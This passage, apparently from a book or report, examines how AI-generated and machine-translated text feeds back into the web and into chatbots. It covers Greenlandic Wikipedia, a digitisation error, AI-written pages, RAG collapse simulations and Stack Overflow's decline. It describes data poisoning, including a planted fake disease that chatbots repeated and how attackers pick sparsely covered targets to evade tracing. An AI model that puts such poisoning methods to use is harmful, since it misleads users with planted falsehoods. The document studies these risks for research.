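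In small languages, faithful copying and gradual loss can happen together. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but its edition of Wikipedia attracted only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades. Other people filled it with machine translations, first from experimental Greenlandic software and later from tools such as Google Translate. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), MF-W, a member of Wikipedia's language committee, wrote that the software had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete the nonsense. On 12 September 2025 the committee accepted a proposal to close the edition.

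Whether an edition can work doesn't depend only on the number of speakers. In 2020 the same committee approved one in Inari Sámi, which only a few hundred people in Finland speak. One contributor, Fabrizio Brecciaroli, had written something for it every day since February of that year (Wikimedia Norge, 2020). Greenlandic lacked a group of people willing to write and check articles. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the failed edition as part of a wider marginalisation of the language. Greenlanders often study in Denmark, for example, where Danish and English dominate academic life.

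Bad translations in an encyclopedia can also affect later software. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and developers collect many of these pairs from the web. If earlier software wrote one of the sentences, the new system learns to reproduce its mistakes. Developers often include Wikipedia several times in a language model's training data because they consider it high quality, so bad translations there may get extra weight.

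Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how much of the web such translations make up. They started with sentence pairs from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and joined pairs that shared a sentence. If "hello" matched "hola" on one page and "olá" on another, all three went into one group. The result was 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. They then compared sentences that appear in only two languages with those that appear in many.

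| Languages in the group | Share of all translated sentences | Average quality score | Average length in English (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

The quality scores are a program's estimates of how good each translation is. The more languages a sentence appears in, the worse its translations are, which suggests that software produced most of them. The content also changes with the number of languages. When Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences, the vast majority came from undemanding English articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy, or six tips for new boat owners. Someone had apparently produced these articles to earn advertising money,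 then translated them into as many languages as possible to earn more.

The last three rows add up to 57.1%, which is the share of *translated* sentences that exist in three or more languages. It doesn't directly measure the web as a whole, though it is easy to misquote that way. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the underlying crawls had any translation. The problem is concentrated in languages with less text online. Sentences in the ten smallest languages of the collection appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest.

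The collection process may favour machine output. The program that matched the sentences is based on a small translation model. In a test on texts with known translators, it rated machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, by about three percentage points. A developer who uses such a program to gather training data will tend to select machine translations. Le's filter for likely text had a similar bias towards what models already do well.

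Thompson and colleagues didn't train a translation system with and without the suspect sentences, so damage to later systems is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because other researchers have found that filtering out bad sentence pairs improves translation. The study's web crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT, and free translation software had been online since 1997, so this loop is much older than the current worry about AI text. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes may be harder to spot.

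### A microscope that doesn't exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated accidents. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed papers in two columns, and the software later used to digitise them read across the gap, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right. Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was probably a translation error, because scanning electron microscopy is a real technique and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

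The phrase became more common in the 2020s. To find out whether language models had learned it, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models extracts from the original papers and had them continue the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing public information about the models' training data, the team concluded that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl.

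There is good evidence that the phrase got into the models, but weaker evidence that the models put it into new papers. If a model reproduces the phrase when continuing an extract from an old paper, it has memorised the error, but it might not write it unprompted in a new one. The 2017 and 2019 papers can't have come from GPT-3, which didn't exist yet, and the same translation error or plagiarism could explain some of the later ones. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, told Retraction Watch (2025) that a model may have picked up the phrase from a bad scan, and that a network of fraudsters may then have plagiarised the model's text from paper to paper.

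By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature had retracted one of them in 2024, after an investigator matched it to a Telegram advertisement offering places on its author list. Elsevier at first defended another. The journal's editor-in-chief explained the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material was bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction, but until then the editor's explanation had lent authority to a meaningless phrase.

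### An invented disease

Tracing an error backwards leaves gaps like these, which a Swedish experiment avoided by planting the error first and watching where it went. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. The team put two fake studies of it on a preprint server, a site for papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Within weeks, Futurism reported, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were describing the condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* drew attention to how obvious the fakery was, and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* opened with the advice a user with sore eyes might have received.

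The invention then reached the medical literature. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the fake studies as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper once the hoax came out. Futurism and Nurse.org both draw on one report in *Nature*, so their articles should not be counted as independent confirmation, but anyone can check the retraction separately.

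A few weeks is a short time for a developer to train and release a new model, so the chatbots more likely found the studies by searching the web. If so, the error could spread without entering any model's weights.

### Accidents and attacks

Data poisoning is the corruption of a source that others learn from. Security researchers usually use the term for a deliberate attack, but most of the people in these cases did not intend to corrupt anything. The operators of advertising sites wanted clicks, the sellers of fake papers wanted customers, and whoever scanned *Bacteriological Reviews* was presumably trying to preserve it. Breves and Osmanovic Thunström did plant falsehoods on purpose, one as a joke and the other as a test. Some marketers and propagandists deliberately create circular reporting by placing a claim with a minor outlet, waiting for a bigger one to quote it, and then citing the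 bigger one.

An attacker can also choose the target. The two fake studies on bixonimania were a negligible part of the web, but on the day they appeared they made up nearly everything written about it, so a model or search engine asked about it had little else to draw on. Ten false pages about coffee would have little effect because there are millions of others. Nobody chooses where accidental errors land, and most of them probably land on subjects where correct texts outnumber them. The aardvark and the microscope survived because each happened to land where nothing contradicted it. The whole Greenlandic language is in that position, so a few people with translation software could supply much of its encyclopedia.

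Errors that become their own source are a further risk to rare subjects, which sampling already tends to remove from a model. The few accurate texts that remain about these subjects are the easiest to outnumber with false ones.

Accidents tend to be easier to trace than attacks. Nobody is hiding them, and they often leave an odd phrase that a search engine can find. A competent attacker would avoid odd phrases, use many accounts and write something plausible. But at least one person knows the whole story of an attack. The same was true of the Wikipedia hoax, whose author could explain it to a journalist. Nobody knows the whole story of the microscope error, so Snoswell and colleagues had to reconstruct its route from the behaviour of successive models.

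### What catches these errors

Dates are the best evidence of whether a claim's sources trace back to the claim itself. The Signpost recommends checking whether a piece of information existed before it appeared on Wikipedia, which is possible because Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every version of every article. The phrase "Brazilian aardvark" appeared nowhere online before July 2008, which almost proves that it originated on Wikipedia, though it could have existed earlier in speech or print. A model's weights contain no dates, so the nearest substitute is to compare older models. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 helped Snoswell and colleagues narrow down when the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" entered the training data, but they could only infer which dataset it came from because OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

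Source rules are harder to apply. Wikipedia tells its editors not to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia, but editors can't easily tell when a journalist has copied a claim from there without saying so. A stricter rule might allow only sources older than the claim's first appearance on Wikipedia. That would have excluded every newspaper that repeated the aardvark claim, but it would also exclude honest reporting on anything recent.

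Human reviewers have caught most of the known cases, sometimes very late. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes an entirely fictional biography of Alan MacMasters, the supposed 19th-century inventor of the toaster, which stayed on Wikipedia for more than a decade and included a photograph, a university education and a handful of citations. Peer reviewers at several journals passed papers containing the nonsense microscope phrase before a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, noticed it in 2022. An automated tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, now searches 130 million articles for the phrase every week. It can find only errors that somebody has already recognised, and a developer who used the same phrase to filter training data would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong.

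The English Wikipedia has enough volunteers to add its own rules. Since August 2025, its editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for rapid deletion. In March 2026, they prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own text or translate from other editions. The translation exception is tolerable where many fluent readers will see the result, but in an edition with one active administrator it would allow roughly what happened to the Greenlandic edition.

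Closing an edition is the last resort. It stops new nonsense from being added and takes away the authority of Wikipedia's name, but it also leaves the language without its own Wikipedia. The committee directed that any remaining Greenlandic articles move to the Incubator, a test site where a future community could take them up. Closure doesn't remove copies made elsewhere. Web crawls from before September 2025 may still contain the old pages, and a developer who trains on them is unlikely to employ anyone who can read Greenlandic to catch the errors.

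## AI-written web pages and the chatbots that cite them

A Swedish team had to plant bixonimania on the web before chatbots could find it. A similar loop could now start without anyone planning it. A chatbot answers a question, someone publishes the answer, and the chatbot later uses that page as a source. How often this can happen depends partly on how much of the web AI has written, and estimates of that share range from a tenth to more than a third.

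### Counting AI-written pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, gives the broadest estimate. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

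AI text is most common on the least central sites, meaning those that few important sites link to. In the most central group, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, it appeared on 11.6% of pages. In the least central group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, it appeared on 27.5%. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will probably see less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

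The Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third. Dolezal and colleagues, who looked only at newly archived English websites, had found about 35% by mid-2025.

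| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text | Corrected for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new, August 2026 | 32.8% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third | No |
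| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived, first half of 2025 | About 35% | No |

The age of the pages explains the gap between Pew's two figures. The figures are consistent if hardly any older pages contain AI text and a little under 30% of all pages are newer than ChatGPT.

The disagreement between Pew and Visokay's team is larger when only English pages are compared. AI text is about half as common on pages without English (17.0%) as on English-only pages (32.8%), so including other languages lowers the overall figure. For English pages alone, the two estimates differ by a factor of three, although they were made a month apart from the same archive and with a detector in common.

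Detector error probably accounts for part of this. Suppose a share $p$ of pages contains AI text. If a detector catches a share $s$ of those pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, it flags

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

A hypothetical detector that catches 60% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 2% of pages if none contained AI text, and 16.5% if a quarter did. Its flag rate therefore overstates the share of AI pages when they are rare and understates it when they are common. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-flag rate $f$ mainly from snapshots taken before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a mistake, and the detection rate $s$ from texts of known origin. Pew reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for detector errors.

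Even so, the detector would have to miss about 70% of AI pages to turn 32.8% into 10%. The teams may also have defined AI text differently. Pew looked for substantial AI editing, while Visokay's team counted AI-edited text in general and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. It isn't clear how much each difference matters, so the share of AI pages is much less certain than its rise, which all three studies found.

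### What has changed so far

Dolezal and colleagues found that in months with more AI text, websites were more alike in meaning but errors were no more common. To compare meanings, they used software that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists. They then averaged the similarity of pairs of websites within each month, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

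The correlation of 0.47 between this average and the amount of AI text is weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two things that rise over the same period will correlate. If a steady trend accounted for 90% of the variation in AI text and 25% of the variation in similarity, and the two were otherwise unconnected, their correlation would be $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.25}$, or 0.47. Comparing month-to-month changes would be a better test, because it removes most of a steady trend.

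Comparing AI sites with other sites also avoids the problem of trends. Pairs of AI sites had an average similarity of 0.070, against 0.053 for pairs of other sites. Subject matter could still explain the difference, for instance if people use AI mostly for marketing pages. The effect on the whole web would be small so far. When 35% of sites are AI-written, only about 12% of pairs consist of two AI sites, so average similarity rises by about 4% if mixed pairs are no more alike than pairs of other sites.

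The finding on errors comes from very little data. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each website, and 50 people searched for evidence for or against them. Each person checked claims from five websites, so the team had fewer than eight websites and at most 38 claims per month. If 5% of claims were really false, chance would typically shift a monthly figure by three or four percentage points, so the team could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors.

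To measure style, Dolezal's team counted the three-character sequences that two texts shared, though another part of the paper describes the measure as a comparison of style embeddings. These counts depend heavily on subject and on common English words, so they could miss the spread of a uniform tone. Pew's word counts do point to a change in style. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, to 2.4 per 10,000 words.

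AI rewriting can also make texts less alike. Johansen and Baumann simulated this in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), using 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. On each topic, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with AI rewrites of other articles. The original articles on a topic were very similar, with an average similarity score of 0.838, because many Danish outlets print text from the same news agency, Ritzau. The score fell to 0.809 when rewrites by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced half of the articles.

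When Johansen and Baumann left out articles that relied on the agency, the rewrites instead made coverage more similar. Average similarity rose from 0.762 by between 0.019 and 0.044, depending on the model and the share of rewrites. A rewrite adds variety when it replaces one of several near-identical agency stories, but tends to reduce it when it replaces a journalist's own version. The team had also asked the models to make their articles different from the source, and without that request the gain in variety was roughly half as large.

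The extra variety came with a loss of detail. When DeepSeek adapted the same agency articles as human journalists, it left out 25.4% of the named entities, such as people, places and organisations, while the journalists left out 11.8%. The settings that increased variety the most also tended to lose the most detail. In a longer simulation, later rewrites could copy earlier ones. With half of the articles replaced in each round, similarity fell to 0.809 after the first round but rose to 0.821 after the third, as AI articles increasingly appeared alongside other AI articles.

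### How answers return through search

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. If someone publishes the answer and a search engine indexes it, later answers to the same question can draw on it without any change to the model's weights.

A model trains on trillions of words, but a chatbot answering from search results may rely on ten pages, so chance has far more influence on its answer. With ten rolls per generation, the reweighted die loses on average about half its variety in seven generations.

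Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith tested this kind of loop in *RAG Collapse*. They used 1,019 questions with no single right answer, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, and began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering them. In each round, a model answered the question ten times using the available pages. It was then told to expand one or more of these answers into articles without changing the content, and the articles became sources for the next round.

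They tried three designs. For questions that compare things, such as streamers or restaurants, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same ones. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, every pair of answers they sampled had to say essentially the same thing. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the results were:

| Design | What happens to the sources in each round | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | General questions collapsed at the end |
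|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original source | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One new article joins the pool, and a search picks ten passages | 77% | 75% |

Druck and Smith also tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a larger set of questions. Across all 1,528 runs, about 8% had near-identical answers at the start and 79.6% at the end. When they added no self-written articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

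In the Twitch example, the first ten answers mentioned some streamers every time and others only once or twice. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had started in half of the answers was now in all ten, while another who had often appeared was gone. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers survived. Rarely mentioned names were the most likely to disappear, as with the die, but even names that appeared in every answer at the start dropped out 7% to 10% of the time.

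Unlike a collapsed model, the model in these simulations has lost nothing it learned, so removing the articles it wrote from its sources should bring back the earlier variety. Druck and Smith didn't test this.

The authors work for Graphite Growth, a search-marketing firm whose clients have a commercial interest in which sources chatbots use. A bigger limitation is that no new human pages joined the pool. Most questions in the search design collapsed although the original pages stayed available. But Jangjoo and colleagues' results on retraining suggest that even a small, steady supply of outside data can make a large difference. Real writers would also change some of a chatbot's answer before publishing it. The 79.6% figure therefore applies to a web that no longer receives new human work, and can't be used to predict what will happen on the real one.

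### A preference for its own answers

After a self-written article had replaced just one of the five to ten original sources, 23% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, nearly as many as when self-written articles had replaced every source (29%).

One article can do this because the model cites it so often. In the first round where self-written articles competed with the original sources, the model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. The self-written articles answered the question more directly, but when Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. They suspect a "self-bias", but can't tell whether it is towards the model's style or its conclusions.

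Evidence from another experiment counts against style as the explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed work by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five favoured the AI descriptions. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges did so 36% of the time. But a model chose its own descriptions only about two percentage points more often than the general appeal of the text would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more.

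The two findings are compatible if a model favors text that gives its own answer, rather than text in its own prose. Laurito's team gave the models two descriptions of the same item. In Druck and Smith's study, the article the model wrote repeated the answer it had just given to the same question. Żatuchin notes a similar overlap in a study by Tan and colleagues, where the model's text also restated its existing beliefs.

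If the answer is what matters, people can feed a chatbot's answers back to it without publishing any AI text. A journalist might ask a chatbot for the ten best films, then write an article about them in her own words. The chatbot could later find its own list in her article, and a detector would correctly label the article as human-written. Druck and Smith raise this possibility, which limits how much filtering out AI-written pages could help.

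### AI pages that outrank human ones

Before a chatbot can cite a page, a search system has to find it. Dai and colleagues showed that some search systems rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, and called this "source bias". *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a hypothesis that these systems treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. If so, they would favour common wording, as Le's filter for likely text did.

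In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company NAVER measured what happens as AI-written pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten pages from Google and added AI-written pages one at a time, up to 20. A small, cheap model wrote each added page by combining some of the original ten, with instructions to use keywords that would help the page rank well.

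| AI share of all pages | AI share of the top ten, keyword ranking | AI share of the top ten, language-model ranking | Correct answers, keyword ranking | Correct answers, language-model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

With keyword ranking and all 20 AI pages present, each AI page had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, and each original page about 19%. The answers stayed just as accurate. The AI pages were more likely than the originals to contain the right answer (67% compared with 52%), probably because each combined several sources. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed that human pages had lost most of their places in the results.

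The model always worked from the original ten human-written pages, never from other AI pages, so the experiment did not test whether accuracy would hold up after many rounds of copying.

In a second test, Yu and colleagues at NAVER added pages with deliberately wrong names and numbers. When these made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under keyword ranking, but almost none when a language model did the ranking. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited the false pages, and accuracy under keyword ranking fell only from 68% to 66%. Language models can catch some bad pages that keyword ranking misses, but ranking with them costs much more.

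### Chatbots that read the same pages

Different chatbots can also become more alike if they read one another's output. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), Wang, Pang and colleagues simulated this with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. They started with a pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrency. At each step, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects, and added it to the pool.

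After 60 steps, nine-tenths of the posts came from the models. A measure of the distance between the models' average answers had fallen from more than 20 to about 5. At the start, one model stressed interest rates and another stressed adoption by companies such as PayPal. By the end, all three used almost the same words to predict growing mainstream adoption, with some risk from volatility and security problems.

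Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for mixtures of bell curves, where each model changes only the weight it gives to each curve. If $\pi_i$ is the weight that model $i$ gives to one of the curves, and each model reads $k$ items from the pool per step, then on average

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}-\pi_j^{(t+1)} \approx \left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\left(\pi_i^{(t)}-\pi_j^{(t)}\right).$$

For large $k$, the factor is about 0.37, so each step removes nearly two-thirds of the difference between any two models. The difference shrinks because all the models move towards the same average. The process is more like people averaging their opinions than like the die.

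The growing pool of posts may also have contributed to the convergence. Each language model read about ten posts at first and about a hundred at the end, and larger random samples from the same pool are more alike, regardless of who wrote the posts. Repeating the simulation with new human posts in place of the models' posts would show how much of the convergence came from the models' own writing.

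Wang and colleagues regard the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. Agreement does no harm if the shared answer is correct. But consulting three chatbots as a check on one another is less useful if all three draw on the same pages.

### What real chatbots cite

Chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary web interfaces. Of the cited pages whose text the researchers could collect, about 16% were AI-written. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because in tests the detector made no mistakes on 200 human texts but missed about 31% of the articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

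Druck and Smith found a far higher rate for ChatGPT, with 38.9% of cited pages in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They used a different detector, counted pages that mixed human and AI text, and asked different questions. In June, the rate was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for general ones. Companies have an obvious reason to publish pages that recommend their own products in answer to comparison questions.

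The AI-written pages come mostly from sites that chatbots rarely cite. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-written pages. A chatbot that used only well-known sites would avoid most AI text but would also lose the small sites that may be the only source on a rare subject.

New claims can appear in chatbots' answers quickly. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it on sites the tools use. Most of the researchers' other topics did not make it into the answers. Perhaps the invented concept did because, like bixonimania, it had no accurate pages to compete with.

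Chatbots also add claims of their own. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews has no support in the sources cited for it. Such a claim may still be true, but if someone publishes the summary, another chatbot can cite that page as support. If each summary became the only source for the next, and the rate stayed the same, about half of the original claims would be gone or unsupported after six rounds.

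Real chatbots may already give people a narrower view as well. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots exposed users to a much smaller range of knowledge than a basic web search did. Summarising or the models' original training could cause this narrowing without a feedback loop.

Each of these studies observed one step of the loop in real products, but only simulations have followed the whole loop, from answer to web page to narrower answer. Druck and Smith could not tell which of the AI-written pages that ChatGPT cites began as ChatGPT's own answers, although pages of that kind caused collapse in their simulations. Researchers could look for the loop by asking chatbots the same questions every month, saving the answers and cited pages, and checking for new pages that repeat an earlier answer. The loop would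 be the likely cause if answers narrowed soon after such pages appeared and became more varied again when the researchers blocked those pages from the search.

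## Question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT

Chatbots can also reduce the supply of fresh data, because someone who gets an answer in a private chat has less reason to ask in public. The clearest example is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers have answered each other's questions for free since 2008. Anyone can read the exchanges later, including AI developers looking for training data. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that the first Llama model, among others, was trained partly on data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. If programmers now ask models instead, later models will have fewer new answers to learn from. This could do damage even if nobody published a false or AI-written page.

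### From 207,204 questions a month to 1,442

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,000 |
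| January–July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. July 2026, the last full month in the data, had 1,442, up from 1,076 in June. The counts leave out deleted questions, so the figure for any month can shrink later. That probably explains why Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, while PPC Land's later count was 3,314.

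The decline began long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* attributes it partly to moderators, who closed so many newcomers' questions that it took real effort to ask one that stayed open. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation.

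These older problems can't explain most of the later fall simply by continuing. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, programmers would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, but they asked 87% fewer than that. Strict moderation may still have made people more willing to leave once they had an alternative. The decline may also have reinforced itself, since experts have less reason to answer questions on a site that fewer people read.

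### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The team fitted the equation

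$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta D_{p,t},$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the usual level of site $p$, $\lambda_t$ captures anything that affected all the sites in week $t$, and $D_{p,t}$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.163. Since $e^{-0.163}$ is 0.85, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer questions and answers over the first six months than the other sites would lead one to expect. The gap grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

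The team regards its 25% estimate as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. But the estimate could also be too high, because Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and Zheng that questions and answers declined after such a ban. Because the two events were so close together, the comparison can't separate the effect of people switching to ChatGPT from the effect of the ban.

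In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a clear fall, using different comparisons. They used a weighted mix of other popular websites to predict Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had reduced it by about a million visitors a day, or 12%. The number of questions on the 50 most popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier.

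Burtch and colleagues then repeated the second test on Reddit, where groups of programmers discuss many of the same topics, and found no detectable decline. They attribute this to social ties. In their explanation, people use Stack Overflow to exchange information, while programmers on Reddit also come for company, which a chatbot replaces less easily. However, the study didn't measure these ties. People also use Reddit for news, opinions and career advice, so a group could lose most of its technical questions without losing many posts. Counting only the technical questions on both sites would be a fairer test.

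### Easy questions and weak questions

ChatGPT displaced good posts as well as bad ones, which makes the loss more serious. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured quality by the votes each post received in its first five weeks, and found that the share of posts with negative scores hardly changed. Both beginners and experienced users posted less. Posts fell by about 22% among users with one to ten earlier posts and among those with 11 to 100, and by 15% among the most experienced users.

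Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest fall, 8%, among people posting for the first time, but Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. Different measures may explain some of the conflict. Burtch's team measured the age of people's accounts, whereas del Rio-Chanona's team counted earlier posts, and someone can have an old account without ever having posted.

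Over a longer period, the questions did become harder. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python into basic, intermediate and advanced. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic. Three years later, only 7% were, while the advanced share had risen from 15% to 54%. Basic and intermediate questions declined most on subjects with many earlier posts, which models had probably learned best. Across 30 programming languages, questions fell most steeply for the most popular ones.

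This is compatible with the stable votes, since an easy question can be clear and useful. The number of advanced questions may still have fallen. If the Python shares held for the whole site, it would have dropped from about 200,000 in 2022 to at most 59,000 in 2025. The classification is also imperfect. Han's team checked the language model only against the 124 questions on which four human judges agreed, and left out the other 200 that the judges had rated, which were presumably harder to classify.

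Questions about new problems may have fared better in the early months. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. These new combinations are especially valuable as fresh data because the archive doesn't already contain the answers.

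The people who answer questions have also changed. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) identified users who had mostly asked questions in the year before ChatGPT and users who had mostly answered them. In the following year, the usual askers posted more answers, which increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, but a smaller share of them was accepted by the person who had asked the question. The usual answerers posted less, and a larger share of their answers was accepted.

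Part of this shift could come from the sorting, because people chosen for asking unusually many questions one year tend to behave more typically the next, even if nothing else changes. The sorting period also ended exactly when ChatGPT appeared. The growing similarity to ChatGPT's answers is better evidence that the askers were using it. Some of the answers people still post on Stack Overflow may therefore be copied from a model, despite the ban.

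### Rogers' paradox

Stack Overflow is an example of people choosing between asking a model and contributing to a public source. Theorists of cultural evolution have long studied a similar choice, between copying others and learning for oneself.

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population in a changing environment. Some people find out the best behaviour for themselves, which takes time or carries a risk, and others avoid this by copying somebody. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they could copy has learned recently, so copiers get good information without the time or risk of learning, and do better than the learners. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and more of what they pick up is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers and learners do equally well.

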